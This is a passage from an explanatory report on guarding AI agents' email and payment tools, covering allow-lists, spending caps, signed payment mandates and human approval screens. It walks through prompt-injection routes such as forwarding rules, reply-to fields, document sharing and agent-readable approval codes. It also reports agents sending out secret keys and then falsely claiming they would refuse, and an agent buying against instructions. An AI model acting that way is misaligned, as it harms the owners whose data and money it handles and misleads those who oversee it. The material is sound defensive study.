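| Reply and forward tools | No, if they are separate tools | Apply the recipient list to them too |
| Forwarding rule in the mailbox settings | No, because the email service makes the copies later | Deny the agent access to those settings |
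| Calendar invitation | No, because the calendar service emails the guests | Check the guests against the list |
| Shared document | No | Check the people who get access |
| Attachment | It checks the recipient but not the file | Hold attachments that the task did not call for |
| Chat message | No | Limit the agent to certain conversations |
| Program run by the agent | No | Keep email passwords from it and restrict its network access |

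A forwarding rule can do the most damage because the agent only needs to create it once. The email service then sends a copy of every matching message to the chosen address, even when the agent is switched off.

The recipients of a reply may not appear in the tool call. AgentMail's reply call takes the original message's identifier and the new text, but no address, so the guard has to look up who would receive the reply and check them against the list. AgentMail's send call also has a `reply_to` field, which determines where the recipient's answer will go. The guard should check this field too, because if it contains an attacker's address, a customer could receive a proper email and send private details back to the attacker.

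Nylas recommends taking a reply's recipients from the original message and ignoring any that the model proposes, so that an injection in the email's body cannot add a recipient. But the sender chose the original message's reply address. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire found a similar weakness in some chatbots, which sent replies to everyone copied on the incoming message. An attacker could pose as a customer, copy in their own address, and receive the customer's data. Nylas's method ignores copied addresses but accepts the reply address, so a firm using it should check that address against its allow-list.

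A monitor can miss every attack that uses a route it wasn't trained on. Leong trained a detector on attacks that sent data by email, then tried it on 37 successful attacks in which the agent shared a document with the attacker instead. It flagged none of them at first, but caught all 37 once Leong made it treat document sharing as sending email. An agent can also send data out by putting it in the address of a web page it requests. In Shavit's recordings, exempting web page fetches from the full set of checks raised the attack success rate from 2.0% to 5.8%.

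The owner should keep a log from the email service, where the agent cannot edit it, because the agent's own account of what it sent is unreliable. *LITMUS* (2026), a benchmark that runs agents on real operating systems, includes a case in which an agent used a command-line email program to send out a settings file containing secret keys. The agent then said in its final message that it would refuse any request to move private credentials to an outsider.

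### What email services and OpenClaw offer

An operator can close several of these gaps by having the email service enforce the list. AgentMail rejects a message to a forbidden recipient on every sending route it offers, including replies, forwards and saved drafts. A program the assistant wrote would face the same check if it sent through AgentMail, as long as the program's key could not edit the list. Calendar invitations, shared documents and chat messages from other services would still need their own checks.

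Two of AgentMail's defaults could surprise an owner. A list of permitted recipients permits everyone until it has an entry. And according to AgentMail's *Lists*, a match on an inbox's list takes priority over the organization's lists, so someone who can edit the inbox's list could permit a recipient the organization has blocked.

Nylas rules can block messages to forbidden recipients before they leave its service. The rules cover bcc addresses and envelope addresses, which email servers use for delivery and can differ from the ones a reader sees. They apply to all of an operator's agents that send through the same application. A non-programmer can update the blocked addresses without changing the rules. For a list of permitted recipients, however, Nylas tells operators in its documentation to put the check in their own code. A program that obtained the Nylas key could bypass that check.

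In OpenClaw, an operator can restrict the message tool to the current conversation or the current messaging provider. Release notes in *npm openclaw 2026.5.12-beta.1* describe how to set the conversation limit for a single agent, and how to let that agent send messages but not take other message actions. These settings could restrict an assistant that answers customers while leaving the owner's private assistant less restricted. But because the settings limit messages by conversation, they do not replace a list of allowed email addresses.

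### When the list permits the wrong message

Anna Berg's payslip went to the wrong person because the guard accepted any address at the firm's domain. Nylas recommends finding such mistakes with a dry run, in which the agent writes and addresses emails as usual but the guard sends none of them. The operator reviews at least 14 days of these emails by hand and does not put the agent into use if even one would have gone to the wrong person. At 20 emails a day, that is 280 emails, and even if all of them were correct, the true error rate could still be about 1%, or roughly one email a week. Listing exact addresses for colleagues who receive payslips would also help, although the agent could still confuse two people on the list.

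An email to an approved recipient can also contain information that person shouldn't receive. *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (2026) gives the example of an agent emailing a confidential business plan to an executive at a potential competitor. The message looks like ordinary correspondence about a partnership, and the executive could well be on the allow-list.

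The simplest remedy is to let the assistant write drafts that only a person can send. AgentMail lets an operator give an agent a key that can create drafts but not send them. Reviewing drafts takes the owner time, so she might require it only for messages with attachments or personal data. Zoho's *The security model for AI agent email* (2026) recommends scanning outgoing mail for personal data and passwords and sending suspicious messages to a person for approval. A scanner could recognize a bank account number, but it would have trouble telling whether a particular customer should receive it.

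*Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks whose data a message contains. In one example, an agent cannot find the health records of a patient called Joyce and returns Jake's instead. The system keeps a database of the records the agent has read. One rule lets a reply contain a social security number only if it belongs to the patient named in the request. The system blocks a reply that breaks the rule and tells the agent why, so that the agent can try again with the right record. Across four benchmarks, this approach reduced attack success rates from 30–74% to 0.2–14%, and the agents completed up to 12.7% more tasks.

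The firm could have a similar rule that each customer's invoice may go only to that customer. Such rules work only as well as they recognize the data. The example rule searches the reply for the number as it appears in the record, so it might miss the same number with different spacing. Writing the rules also takes some effort. Summers and colleagues had a model draft most of theirs and people check them.

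An intruder who breaks into a customer's mailbox can read whatever the assistant sends there, because the customer's address is still on the allow-list. The intruder can also write to the assistant as the customer and ask for more. In *ClawSafety* (2026), a study of attacks on agents, requests for data succeeded most often when they appeared to come from a team leader or direct manager. The agents always rejected requests from unknown addresses.

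The guard could offer some protection here by holding emails with attachments for an hour and showing them to the owner, who could cancel one that looked odd or phone the customer. This helps only if somebody checks the queue or learns of the break-in within that hour. The firm can also limit what each contact may receive, since a supplier never needs the customer list. Either measure could miss an intruder who collected information through a series of ordinary-looking emails.

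Finally, a list can block messages that the firm wants to send. When a new customer asks for a quote, the list blocks the assistant's reply because the customer's address is not on it yet. Nylas acknowledges that a fixed list does not suit agents that contact new prospects, and recommends limits on sending and a person's approval before the first email to a new domain.

The firm could also let the assistant reply to people who are not on the list but not write to them first. Zoho similarly recommends sending limits that distinguish replies from messages to new contacts. A reply-only rule would stop an injection from sending mail to an address that has never written to the firm, but an attacker could write first and receive a reply. Replies to strangers should therefore have no attachments, and an agent without access to the rest of the firm's mailbox should write them. That agent could still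 answer the new customer from the public price list.

### Chatbots that email transcripts

Many customer-service chatbots offer to email the customer a transcript of the chat, so the company cannot list every recipient in advance. Inti De Ceukelaire, a founding member of the bug bounty company Intigriti, spoke about the risks of this feature at the security conference DEF CON in 2026. An attacker can use it to send a phishing email, because the transcript includes whatever the attacker typed and the company's own system sends it.

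Ayoub and De Ceukelaire write that most security teams would not consider this a serious flaw by itself. But in one case, the chatbot also continued conversations by email and did not properly check who sent the messages it received. By forging a customer's address and adding a simple prompt, De Ceukelaire got it to send that customer a phishing email from the company's support address. The customer would have had good reason to trust the email because it really came from the company.

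De Ceukelaire earned more than $50,000 in rewards for the flaws covered in the talk, many of which didn't involve transcripts. The write-up doesn't give the number of chatbots tested, so it shows that the problem exists in real products but not how common it is.

A list of all the company's customers would not have prevented this, because the victim was a customer. The company could instead require a login and send the transcript only to the address already confirmed for that account. An attacker who logged in to their own account could then send the phishing text only to themselves. A reader's comment under Schneier on Security's *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot* (2026) similarly proposes sending password resets only to addresses that the user has already registered securely.

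## Which limits on payments hold when the agent is wrong?

The guard on `pay_invoice` can approve a wrong payment, for instance if the owner mistyped an account number in the supplier records. A spending cap still limits the loss, because it applies whatever the reason for the payment. Other limits restrict whom the assistant can pay, how often it can pay and how long its permission lasts.

| Limit | What it does | Who can enforce it | What still gets through |
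|---|---|---|---|
| Cap per payment | Refuses any payment above a set amount | The payment service or the guard | Many smaller payments |
| Cap per period | Refuses a payment that would take the total for a day, week or month above a set amount | The payment service or the guard | Wrong payments below the cap |
| Payee list | Refuses payments to any account not on the list | The payment service or the guard | Wrong payments to listed accounts |
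| Credential for one purchase | Pays only for a particular basket at a particular shop | The company that issues the credential and the shop's payment processor | A purchase that the buyer approved by mistake |
| Expiry | Ends the permission at a set time | Whoever checks the credential | Anything before that time |
| Idempotency key | Marks repeated requests as the same payment | The payment service | A repeat request with a new key |

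An idempotency key works like the unique keys Nylas uses for emails. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase tells agents to create the key before paying and to reuse it if the request times out, because a new key could tie up the money twice. Reusing the key doesn't help if the agent finds the same invoice a week later and creates a new one. The guard could instead build the key from the supplier's name and the invoice number, and keep its own record of paid invoices in case the service deletes old keys.

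### How much can the firm lose?

Suppose the firm sets caps of $50 per payment and $200 per day, and the assistant then makes wrong payments as fast as it can. The daily cap stops it after four $50 payments, so if nobody notices for three days, the firm loses at most $600. The $50 cap alone would hardly limit the loss, since one $50 payment every ten seconds comes to $18,000 an hour.

If the cap resets at midnight, the assistant can make four payments at 11:58 p.m. and four more at 12:01 a.m., spending $400 within minutes. A rolling cap counts everything paid in the previous 24 hours, so at 12:01 a.m. it would still include the first $200 and block the next four payments.

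The midnight reset can raise the three-day figure too. An error that starts late on Monday evening and lasts 72 hours touches four dates, so it can cost $800. For a daily cap *D* and an error that lasts *h* hours, the largest losses are

rolling cap: *D* × (*h* / 24, rounded up)

midnight reset: *D* × (the number of dates the error touches)

The actual loss would usually be smaller, because the firm's genuine payments count toward the same cap. Caps for longer periods help when an error goes unnoticed for long. At $200 a day, an error would cost $6,000 over 30 days, but a monthly cap would limit the loss to $1,000 a month if set at that amount.

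Caps this low would also block most of the firm's real bills, and caps high enough to allow those bills would usually allow a forged one too. To pay the €2,400 invoice automatically, the owner might need caps of €3,000 per payment and €5,000 per day. The forged invoice would pass both, and the firm could lose €15,000 if nobody noticed the fraud for three days.

### Adding a payee list

A payee list would block payment of the forged invoice, as long as the thief's account isn't on the list. The table shows how each added limit changes the largest possible loss over three calendar days for a firm with five suppliers.

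| Limits | To a thief with an unlisted account | To one dishonest supplier | In total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 per payment | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| The same, plus $200 per day | $600 | $600 | $600 |
| The same, plus a payee list | $0 | $600 | $600 |
| The same, plus $50 per payee per day | $0 | $150 | $600 |

The list doesn't reduce the total, because the assistant can still overpay the firm's own suppliers. But an honest supplier, unlike a thief, will probably return an overpayment or deduct it from the next bill. The list works only if its account numbers are correct, so their source matters as much here as for a single payment.

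The owner should keep the overall daily cap even if every payee has a separate one. With only separate caps of $50, five payees could receive a total of $250 a day, and adding a sixth would raise this to $300 without anyone raising a cap. Dakota, which offers a payment service for software developers, accepts a new payee only if the rule also has an overall ceiling on the amount or number of payments. Replacing one payee with another counts as an addition, because the new payee starts with an unused budget.

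### Why the payment service should enforce the cap

A cap in the harness or guard doesn't count payments that bypass it, such as those from a program that has the payment key. Two copies of the assistant could also keep separate totals and spend $200 each. The payment service handles every payment from the account, so it can avoid both problems by keeping one total. It also runs on computers the assistant can't reach, so an injection can't lead the assistant to edit the cap in a settings file.

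But the service can't check a payment against what the owner asked for, because it receives only an amount, an account and a valid key. These look the same whether the assistant is paying a new bill or last week's again. The firm therefore still needs the guard to compare payments with the task scope. Each service also limits only its own payments, so a company card that the assistant can use needs a separate cap.

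The simplest limit is to give the assistant its own account with only enough money for a week's bills. The assistant can't spend more than that, as long as the account has no overdraft and the assistant can't refill it.

### Circle's agent wallets

Circle issues the stablecoins USDC and EURC, digital tokens designed to keep the value of the dollar and the euro. Its agent wallets let an agent hold and send them without seeing the signing key. An owner who sets limits must set a cap per transaction, per day, per week and per month, and no cap may be larger than the next. Circle rejects any request that exceeds a cap. If the owner sets no limits, the wallet can send at most 100 USDC a month.

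The caps cover only USDC and EURC, although the wallet can also hold other tokens. Lists of permitted recipients apply to one blockchain at a time, so a list the owner sets on one does not restrict recipients on the others.

Another gap is approvals, which let another address withdraw tokens from a wallet later. Circle counts the full approved amount toward the cap, and a recipient list can restrict which addresses get approvals. But the holder of an older approval can use it outside Circle, where none of these checks apply.

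Circle emails a one-time code to confirm each change to the limits. If the small firm's code goes to the mailbox that the assistant reads, an injection could lead the assistant to request a higher cap and confirm it with the code. The owner should register the wallet with an email address whose inbox the assistant can't read.

### Coinbase's November 2026 controls

Coinbase for Agents lets an agent trade from a customer's account. On November 11, 2026, Coinbase added the option for customers to cap each order and the total of all orders over a rolling 24 hours. Coinbase checks every new or edited order on its own servers. When it refuses one, it tells the agent how much of the limit remains. Setting a cap to zero pauses all the agent's orders. Unlike Circle, Coinbase applies no cap until the customer sets one.

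Coinbase values an order when the agent submits it and leaves out fees, so an order at the market price can cost slightly more than the cap. When buying, a customer can avoid this by fixing the amount to spend. The caps don't apply to closing a position, converting currencies or moving money between the customer's own portfolios.

The agent cannot withdraw money from the account, which protects against theft, but it can still lose a lot through bad trades. EconoTimes' *Coinbase Details Fees and Order Controls for ChatGPT Trading Plugin* (2026) reports that customers can also set a loss threshold, after which the agent can't trade until the customer turns trading back on. Customers bear the risk of whatever their agents do, and Coinbase recommends a separate portfolio holding only what the customer is willing to risk.

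The ban on withdrawals has one exception. Through x402, a protocol for small online payments, the agent can pay up to 5 USDC at a time to data providers that Coinbase has selected. A customer might tell the agent to spend no more than 1 USDC in total on research, but Coinbase warns that its servers don't enforce such an instruction. Without another control, the agent could make a hundred payments of 5 USDC and spend 500 USDC.

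Coinbase also has a separate wallet for agents, with caps per call and per session that the agent can't change. A session cap limits the total only if something also limits the number of sessions. If the assistant can open ten sessions with a cap of $50 each, it can spend $500.

### Google's signed mandates

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards. AP2 uses signed records called mandates to let a shop and a payment company check what a buyer authorized an agent to do. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay.

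Suppose the owner wants the assistant to buy printer paper while she is away, for up to $50, from either of two shops. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase works like this:

1. The assistant drafts both mandates in an open form, which sets limits without naming a particular basket.
2. A trusted surface, which is a screen run by ordinary software with no language model involved, shows the owner the limits. She approves them, and the mandates are now signed. They also name the assistant's signing key, so that another agent can't use them.
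3. The assistant fills a basket, and the shop returns a signed record of it.
4. The assistant signs closed mandates for this basket. They include a hash of the shop's record, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the record.
5. The credential provider, which supplies the means of payment, compares the payment mandate with the owner's limits. If it complies, the provider gives the assistant a credential for this purchase.
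6. The shop compares the checkout mandate with its own record and with the owner's limits.
7. The shop's payment processor confirms that the credential is for this basket and processes the payment.
8. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

If the owner is present, she approves the finished basket herself and the open mandates are unnecessary.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the limits that an open mandate can carry, including permitted payees, a range for the amount and a total budget for repeated payments. The mandate can also have an expiry time, which AP2 recommends setting as early as the task allows. Ordinary software must do all the checking, even at a company that uses language models for other work. If the assistant chose a third shop or a $60 basket, the credential provider would refuse the payment at step 5.

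AP2 is weaker against an agent that uses one open mandate for two baskets. It forbids the agent from presenting the mandate again unless the first attempt was rejected, but it relies on the agent, the party most likely to be wrong, to follow that rule. A credential provider could enforce the rule more reliably by recording which mandates it has already accepted.

Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, describes a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway. The retailer has a record of the order, the agent's provider has the instruction and the payment service has the charge, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction. Luitel says AP2's records could help, but that AP2 doesn't specify who bears the loss, how long companies must keep the records or how anyone retrieves them.

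The article's headline goes further and calls Google "no help" when an agent makes an unapproved purchase. That is too strong where every company involved requires mandates. The user never signed one for the shirt, so the credential provider should refuse to pay. But if the agent can also log in to the shop and use a saved card, it can buy the shirt without AP2, which leaves no mandates to use in the dispute.

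The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* for Google's AP2 largely accepts Luitel's narrower point. It describes the records as evidence to help payment networks work out who is liable, and AP2 leaves dispute procedures and record keeping to others. It also presents mandates as proof of what the user intended, but mandates protect against an agent's mistakes only if the user reads the limits before approving them.

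AP2 would be of limited use against the forged invoice today, because it relies on a merchant signing a checkout and its first version was built mainly for cards, with bank transfers planned for later. If suppliers took part, a mandate naming the real supplier as the only payee should stop a payment to anyone else.

### Checking the result as the payment runs

The checks described so far run before the payment, and conditions can change between the check and the payment. *Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) studies this problem in agents that control cryptocurrency wallets. For example, an attacker might raise a token's transfer fee after the guard has approved a transfer. The approval was correct at the time, but the payee still receives too little.

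Ghosh's guard first simulates the transaction on a copy of the blockchain and measures what the wallet would gain and lose. A solver then checks these changes against the owner's policy, allowing for prices that are off by up to 0.5%. In simplified form, the main rules are

*L* ≤ 0.03 × *V* + $25

*S* + *L* ≤ $5,000

Here *V* is the value leaving the wallet, excluding payments to approved payees, which have their own caps. *L* is the part of *V* for which the wallet gets nothing back, and *S* is the total of such losses earlier in the session. An exchange of $1,000 of one token for another may therefore lose at most $55.

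Next, the guard works out conditions the finished transaction must meet, such as a minimum amount the payee receives. The solver proves that any result meeting these conditions also satisfies the policy. The wallet carries out the transaction and tests the conditions as one operation, cancelling all of it if any condition fails. The agent must not hold the signing key, or it could skip these steps.

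Ghosh tested the guard on 260 scripted scenarios, 140 of them harmful. The allow-list in this comparison covered programs on the blockchain as well as payees.

| Guard | Harmful scenarios prevented | Harmless scenarios allowed | Taken or destroyed by attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | $12.18 million |
| Allow-list | 71.4% | 83.3% | $558,000 |
| Simulation and policy check only | 57.9% | 97.5% | $855,000 |
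| Full guard | 93.6% | 97.5% | $42,000 |

In 50 of the harmful scenarios, the attacker changed something between the check and the transaction. The simulation missed all 50 and the allow-list missed 40, but the attacker gained nothing in any of the 50 under the full guard. In ten of the 50, the attacker raised a token's transfer fee from zero to between 30% and 90% after the check. The wallet sent the right amount each time, so only the condition on what the payee received revealed the problem.

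All nine attacks that got past the full guard drained funds slowly. The agent made 20 to 30 exchanges that each lost about 1.8%, which the 3% rule allows. The session budget limited the attacker's gain to between $4,530 and $4,760, compared with up to $10,800 without a guard. An attacker who could continue in a new session would get a new budget, as with Coinbase's session caps.

The budget also refused harmless transactions, because it counts ordinary trading costs as losses. In five sessions of 40 such transactions each, it refused nine in total, all after at least 23 transactions had run in that session.

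Ghosh designed both the guard and the attacks, and warns that 93.6% is not an estimate of how well the guard would do in real use. The allow-list's result also depends on the choice of attacks, because many used programs that weren't on the list.

A smaller test used real models. Claude Opus 5.5 and a Claude Haiku model each carried out ten wallet tasks once, six of which contained an injection. Both models ignored a false invoice with an attacker's address, the case closest to the firm's. A fake bridge, a service that claims to move tokens between blockchains, fooled both models, and they proposed sending money to it. The guard and the allow-list each refused both deposits. By its own account, Haiku also tried to follow two other injections, but a safety filter in the software running it blocked the calls before they reached the guard.

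These episodes are weak evidence of how often such attacks succeed. Even if each model fell for false invoices half the time, both would ignore the single one they received one time in four. Only two proposals, both of the same kind, tested the guard against attacks live. Ghosh also told the agents that they were working on a test blockchain, which may have changed how carefully they behaved. He released the agents' summaries of their actions, but not the full transcripts.

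The method depends on a wallet that can cancel a transaction if its result is wrong. An ordinary bank transfer has no similar feature, so the firm would have to rely on checking payments beforehand and recovering the money afterwards.

### Getting the money back

How much a wrong payment finally costs depends on whether the firm can reverse it.

- **Stablecoins** are the hardest to recover. Coinbase states that settled x402 payments are irreversible, so the firm would depend on the recipient to send the money back. A thief has no reason to do so.
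- **Bank transfers** generally give the sender's bank little control once the money has reached another account. The bank can ask for its return, but a thief may already have moved it. The firm's rights depend on the country, the type of transfer and its contract with the bank.
- **Card payments** usually give the buyer the best chance, because the buyer can dispute a charge with the company that issued the card. The outcome depends on the card's rules and the reason for the dispute. A purchase by the firm's own agent with the firm's own card may be harder to dispute than one by a stranger who stole the number.

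The owner should therefore set the lowest caps on payments she can't reverse. Before she connects the assistant, she should also ask her bank and card company how they treat an agent's mistakes. If the bank lets her schedule transfers, she could have the assistant's payments go out the next morning, so she has time to cancel any that look wrong.

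## When does asking a person to confirm add protection?

A guard can hold a tool call until a person decides whether to allow it. This helps when the person knows something the guard doesn't, or can find it out. The firm's owner can phone a supplier to ask about a new bank account, for example, which no rule in the guard can do. But a confirmation step protects her only under certain conditions:

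- The screen shows the exact recipient, amount and content that the guard will use.
- The approval covers that call and no other.
- The agent cannot give the approval itself.
- Requests are rare enough for her to read them.

The guard also has to determine when to ask the user for confirmation. Zhang and colleagues found that agents overstepped less in runs where they consulted the user, but a model can fail to ask, as Summer Yue's agent did.

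### Two screens for the forged invoice

Suppose the assistant requests the €2,400 payment to the forged account, and the guard holds it because the account is new. A bad screen might show the owner this:

> The assistant wants to pay the Paperco invoice that your accountant forwarded. Allow?
>
> Buttons: "Yes" and "Yes, and don't ask again"

Everything on this screen is true, but the amount and the account are missing. The model wrote the text, so an injection could have influenced it. The second button would also approve later payments that the owner has never seen.

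A good screen might show this:

> Pay €2,400.00 to account 5521 0098? This account is new. Your records list account 3307 4416 for Paperco. The new number comes from the invoice attached to your accountant's email. You have not paid this invoice before. Your approval covers this payment only and expires in one hour. [Refuse] [Pay once]

The guard builds this screen from the held call and the firm's records, without the model's wording. The comparison with the old account is probably the most useful part, because the accountant forwarded the invoice without noticing the new number. The owner still has to phone Paperco before approving, since the screen can't show whether the supplier changed banks.

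Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much such details help. In one example, a user wants to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file and asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the file name look fine, so a reviewer can spot the problem only by knowing what went into the file.

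In one study, 80 volunteers each used one of four screens to decide on 12 requests, half of which broke the user's restrictions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The call's exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a log of every step as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
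| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Only 20 people used each screen, so the difference between the log and the consequence screen could be due to chance. Where a violation depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen. Half the requests in the test were unsafe, which probably kept volunteers more alert than an owner who sees one unsafe request a year. Even so, volunteers with the best screen approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

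### Binding the approval to one call

If the harness records only that the owner said yes, the agent may be able to use her approval for a different payment. European banking rules address this problem for online payments. The approval code must be tied to a specific amount and payee, the payer must see both, and a change to either must make the code invalid.

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, apply the same idea to agents. Their guard, called ASU, runs on a separate computer that the agent can't control. It handles a payment that needs approval like this:

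1. The agent requests the call. ASU converts it to a standard form, stores it and computes its hash, *h*.
2. The owner opens a page on her phone, where ASU shows a card built from the stored call.
3. If she approves, her phone signs a code, *c*, with a passkey. This is a signing key that stays on the phone and that she unlocks herself.
4. ASU checks the signature, marks the approval as used and carries out the stored call.

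In simplified form, the code is

*c* = H(*h*, *id*, *n*)

H is a hash function, *id* identifies the request and *n* is a random number that ASU uses only once. A different amount or account would give a different *h*, so the owner's signature would not match. If the agent sends new arguments with the old approval, ASU rejects them.

Kodathala and colleagues compared ASU with eight alternatives, including no approval, in 27,108 scripted trials. In each scenario, a fully compromised agent tried one technique. They also replayed 609 pairs of user tasks and attacks from AgentDojo. In four of the scripted scenarios, the agent tried to exploit an approval the user had already given. It always succeeded when the approval covered a whole run or session. With ASU, it could not use the approval twice or for a different action.

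Kodathala and colleagues acknowledge that the design would lead one to expect this. They also used a security protocol checker to prove that ASU ties each approval to one call and allows it to be used only once. The proof assumes that the user decides based on the card, that nobody else can register a phone in the user's name, and that the page shows the card accurately.

Some agent toolkits let an action change after a person approves it. Kodathala and colleagues were able to test eight approval features for this problem. Three fully prevented such changes, one gave partial protection, and four failed. A developer using a weaker toolkit can have the guard store each call while it awaits approval, then execute only the stored copy.

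Binding doesn't help if the person approves a false description. In the AgentDojo tests where the agent gave a false description of its action, attacks succeeded 54% of the time when the approver saw that description, and 3% of the time with ASU's card. The approver was a program that compared every detail with the task, more thoroughly than a person would.

Another simulated approver believed the agent's explanation whenever the screen included it. ASU's card normally shows the explanation in a box marked as untrusted, and with this approver the attack success rate was 54% again. Removing the box reduced the rate to 5%, which is a good reason to leave the assistant's explanation off the owner's screen.

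Language models can also act as approvers. Kodathala and colleagues gave 15 of them the same requests in both forms. The models caught 30% of attacks when given the agent's description and 98% when given the card. With the card, they also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test emails contained placeholder text instead of real messages.

### Keeping the approval out of the agent's reach

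A confirmation in the agent's own chat is weak protection because other people may be able to answer it. Kodathala and colleagues cite an incident from *Agents of Chaos* in which an agent asked twice for confirmation of a destructive reset. Both answers came from the person who had requested the reset, who was not the agent's owner.

Approval should therefore come through a separate channel that the agent cannot access. Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues at Cornell Tech and Yale found in *I-HITL* (2026) that a code emailed to an inbox the agent can read does not show that a person approved. They reported this to Circle, which emails such codes before changing a wallet's spending caps. Circle now warns users in its documentation never to give an AI agent unrestricted access to their email, and tells them to enter the codes themselves.

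When an agent has both email and payment tools, anything that can approve a payment or loosen a payment limit must stay out of the mailboxes, chats and devices the agent can use. This includes sign-in codes and password resets for the payment account, since someone who can sign in may also be able to change the limits.

The firm's owner could approve payments in her bank's app on her own phone. If security codes go to her private mailbox, she shouldn't forward its mail to the firm's inbox or stay signed in to that mailbox on the computer where the assistant runs code.

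A separate phone isn't always necessary. In the scripted trials, a confirmation that trusted software displayed on the agent's own computer gave the same result as ASU in 137 of 140 comparisons. The other three differed only because of an optional permission for similar actions. But none of the trials let the attacker take over the computer's display. The firm's assistant can run code on the owner's computer, so the phone is safer there. Confirming on the phone also leaves a signed record of the approval that an outsider can check.

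### What people do with the requests

The largest published figures on how people answer permission requests come from programmers. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's later announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the rate at 97%.

Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, which shows that they do object when they have something more substantial to judge.

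Anthropic's experiment is better evidence of how often people miss danger. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had less to lose and may have paid less attention than usual. The results also come from Anthropic's announcement that it would replace manual approval with an automated reviewer by default, so the company was making a case for fewer requests. The reviewer, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. Even if the testers were unusually careless, the decline over a session suggests that asking more often makes each answer less reliable.

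The automated reviewer also makes mistakes, and in an earlier test it missed 17% of 52 real cases where Claude had gone too far. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For instance, it took a user's request to clean up some work as permission for a destructive command. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves, and a payment to a new account is similarly high-stakes for the firm.

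*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied people who don't work in software as they supervised an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond them. One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action.

That group approved 40% of the actions that went beyond the tasks, though the rate varied a lot by action. Of the 34 people, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, 12 let it permanently delete an old timesheet, 11 let it buy a $25 lounge pass, and 7 let it announce publicly that the user was traveling. The 40% is not an error rate, because some of these people may have liked the idea, and a person who knowingly approves an extra purchase has authorized it. But it does show that a confirmation step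 won't keep an agent within the original request if the extra action sounds useful.

Too many requests can also lead people to turn confirmation off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 user reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, in some cases because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 reports, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

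In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), participants wanted to check some steps along the way instead of waiting until the end, but one said they would rather do the work themselves than check every step.

### What consumer agents ask before sending or buying

Current products ask about different things, and many let the user reduce the number of requests.

OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists sending an email and making a purchase among the actions that may need additional review. OpenAI also lets users approve in advance reading or low-risk actions. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* reports that ChatGPT's browser needs the user's permission by default before using a website, and a separate confirmation for consequential actions.

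In TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*, the writer clicked "Details" to review the exact email before clicking "Allow". A user in a hurry could presumably skip "Details" and approve an email without reading it.

Mistral's agent, Work, asks before it creates, changes, sends, posts or deletes anything in a connected service, according to Mistral's *Safety and approvals*. The firm's assistant would have to ask before sending each email under this rule.

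Anthropic's browser agent lets users approve each action, have an automated reviewer check each action, or skip approvals. In all three modes, it needs explicit permission to enter sensitive information into a website. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, the agent may not make purchases or permanently delete emails or files in any mode, even if the user would approve. A ban like this doesn't depend on the user's attention, but the firm can't use one for `pay_invoice` because it wants the agent to pay its bills.

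In October 2026, Anthropic announced that automated review would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans, so users of those apps will see fewer confirmation requests unless they change the setting. The firm's owner should check her assistant's current default before relying on the assistant to ask her to confirm.

### How many requests a day?

Suppose the firm's assistant makes 65 tool calls on a typical day. The owner could approve every call, or only emails to new recipients, payments to new payees and permanent deletions. The comparison below uses invented but plausible numbers.

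| Tool | Requests if every call needs approval | Requests under the narrower policy |
|---|---|---|
| `read_inbox` | 20 | 0 |
| `send_email` | 20 | 2 (new recipients) |
| `pay_invoice` | 4 | 0.2 (one new payee a week) |
| `delete_message` | 15 | 1 (permanent deletion) |
| `run_code` | 6 | 0 |
| Total per day | 65 | 3.2 |

Over five working days, this comes to 325 requests under the first policy and 16 under the second. If each takes 23.4 seconds, the median in Hossain and colleagues' study when the screen showed exact arguments, the owner spends about 25 minutes a day on requests under the first policy and 75 seconds under the second. The forged invoice triggers a request under both policies, but under the second it is probably the only payment request that week, so she has time to phone the supplier.

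The narrower policy assumes that she can restore ordinary deletions from a trash folder and that the assistant can't use `run_code` to bypass the guard.

The owner also has to set up the rules correctly. Docker's software for running agents lets operators write rules that allow, ask about or deny calls depending on their arguments. According to Docker's *Permissions*, a rule to ask has no effect on a call that another rule allows. If the owner allowed `send_email` for all recipients and added a rule to ask about new ones, she would never be asked. She can instead allow only known recipients and let the guard ask about the rest.

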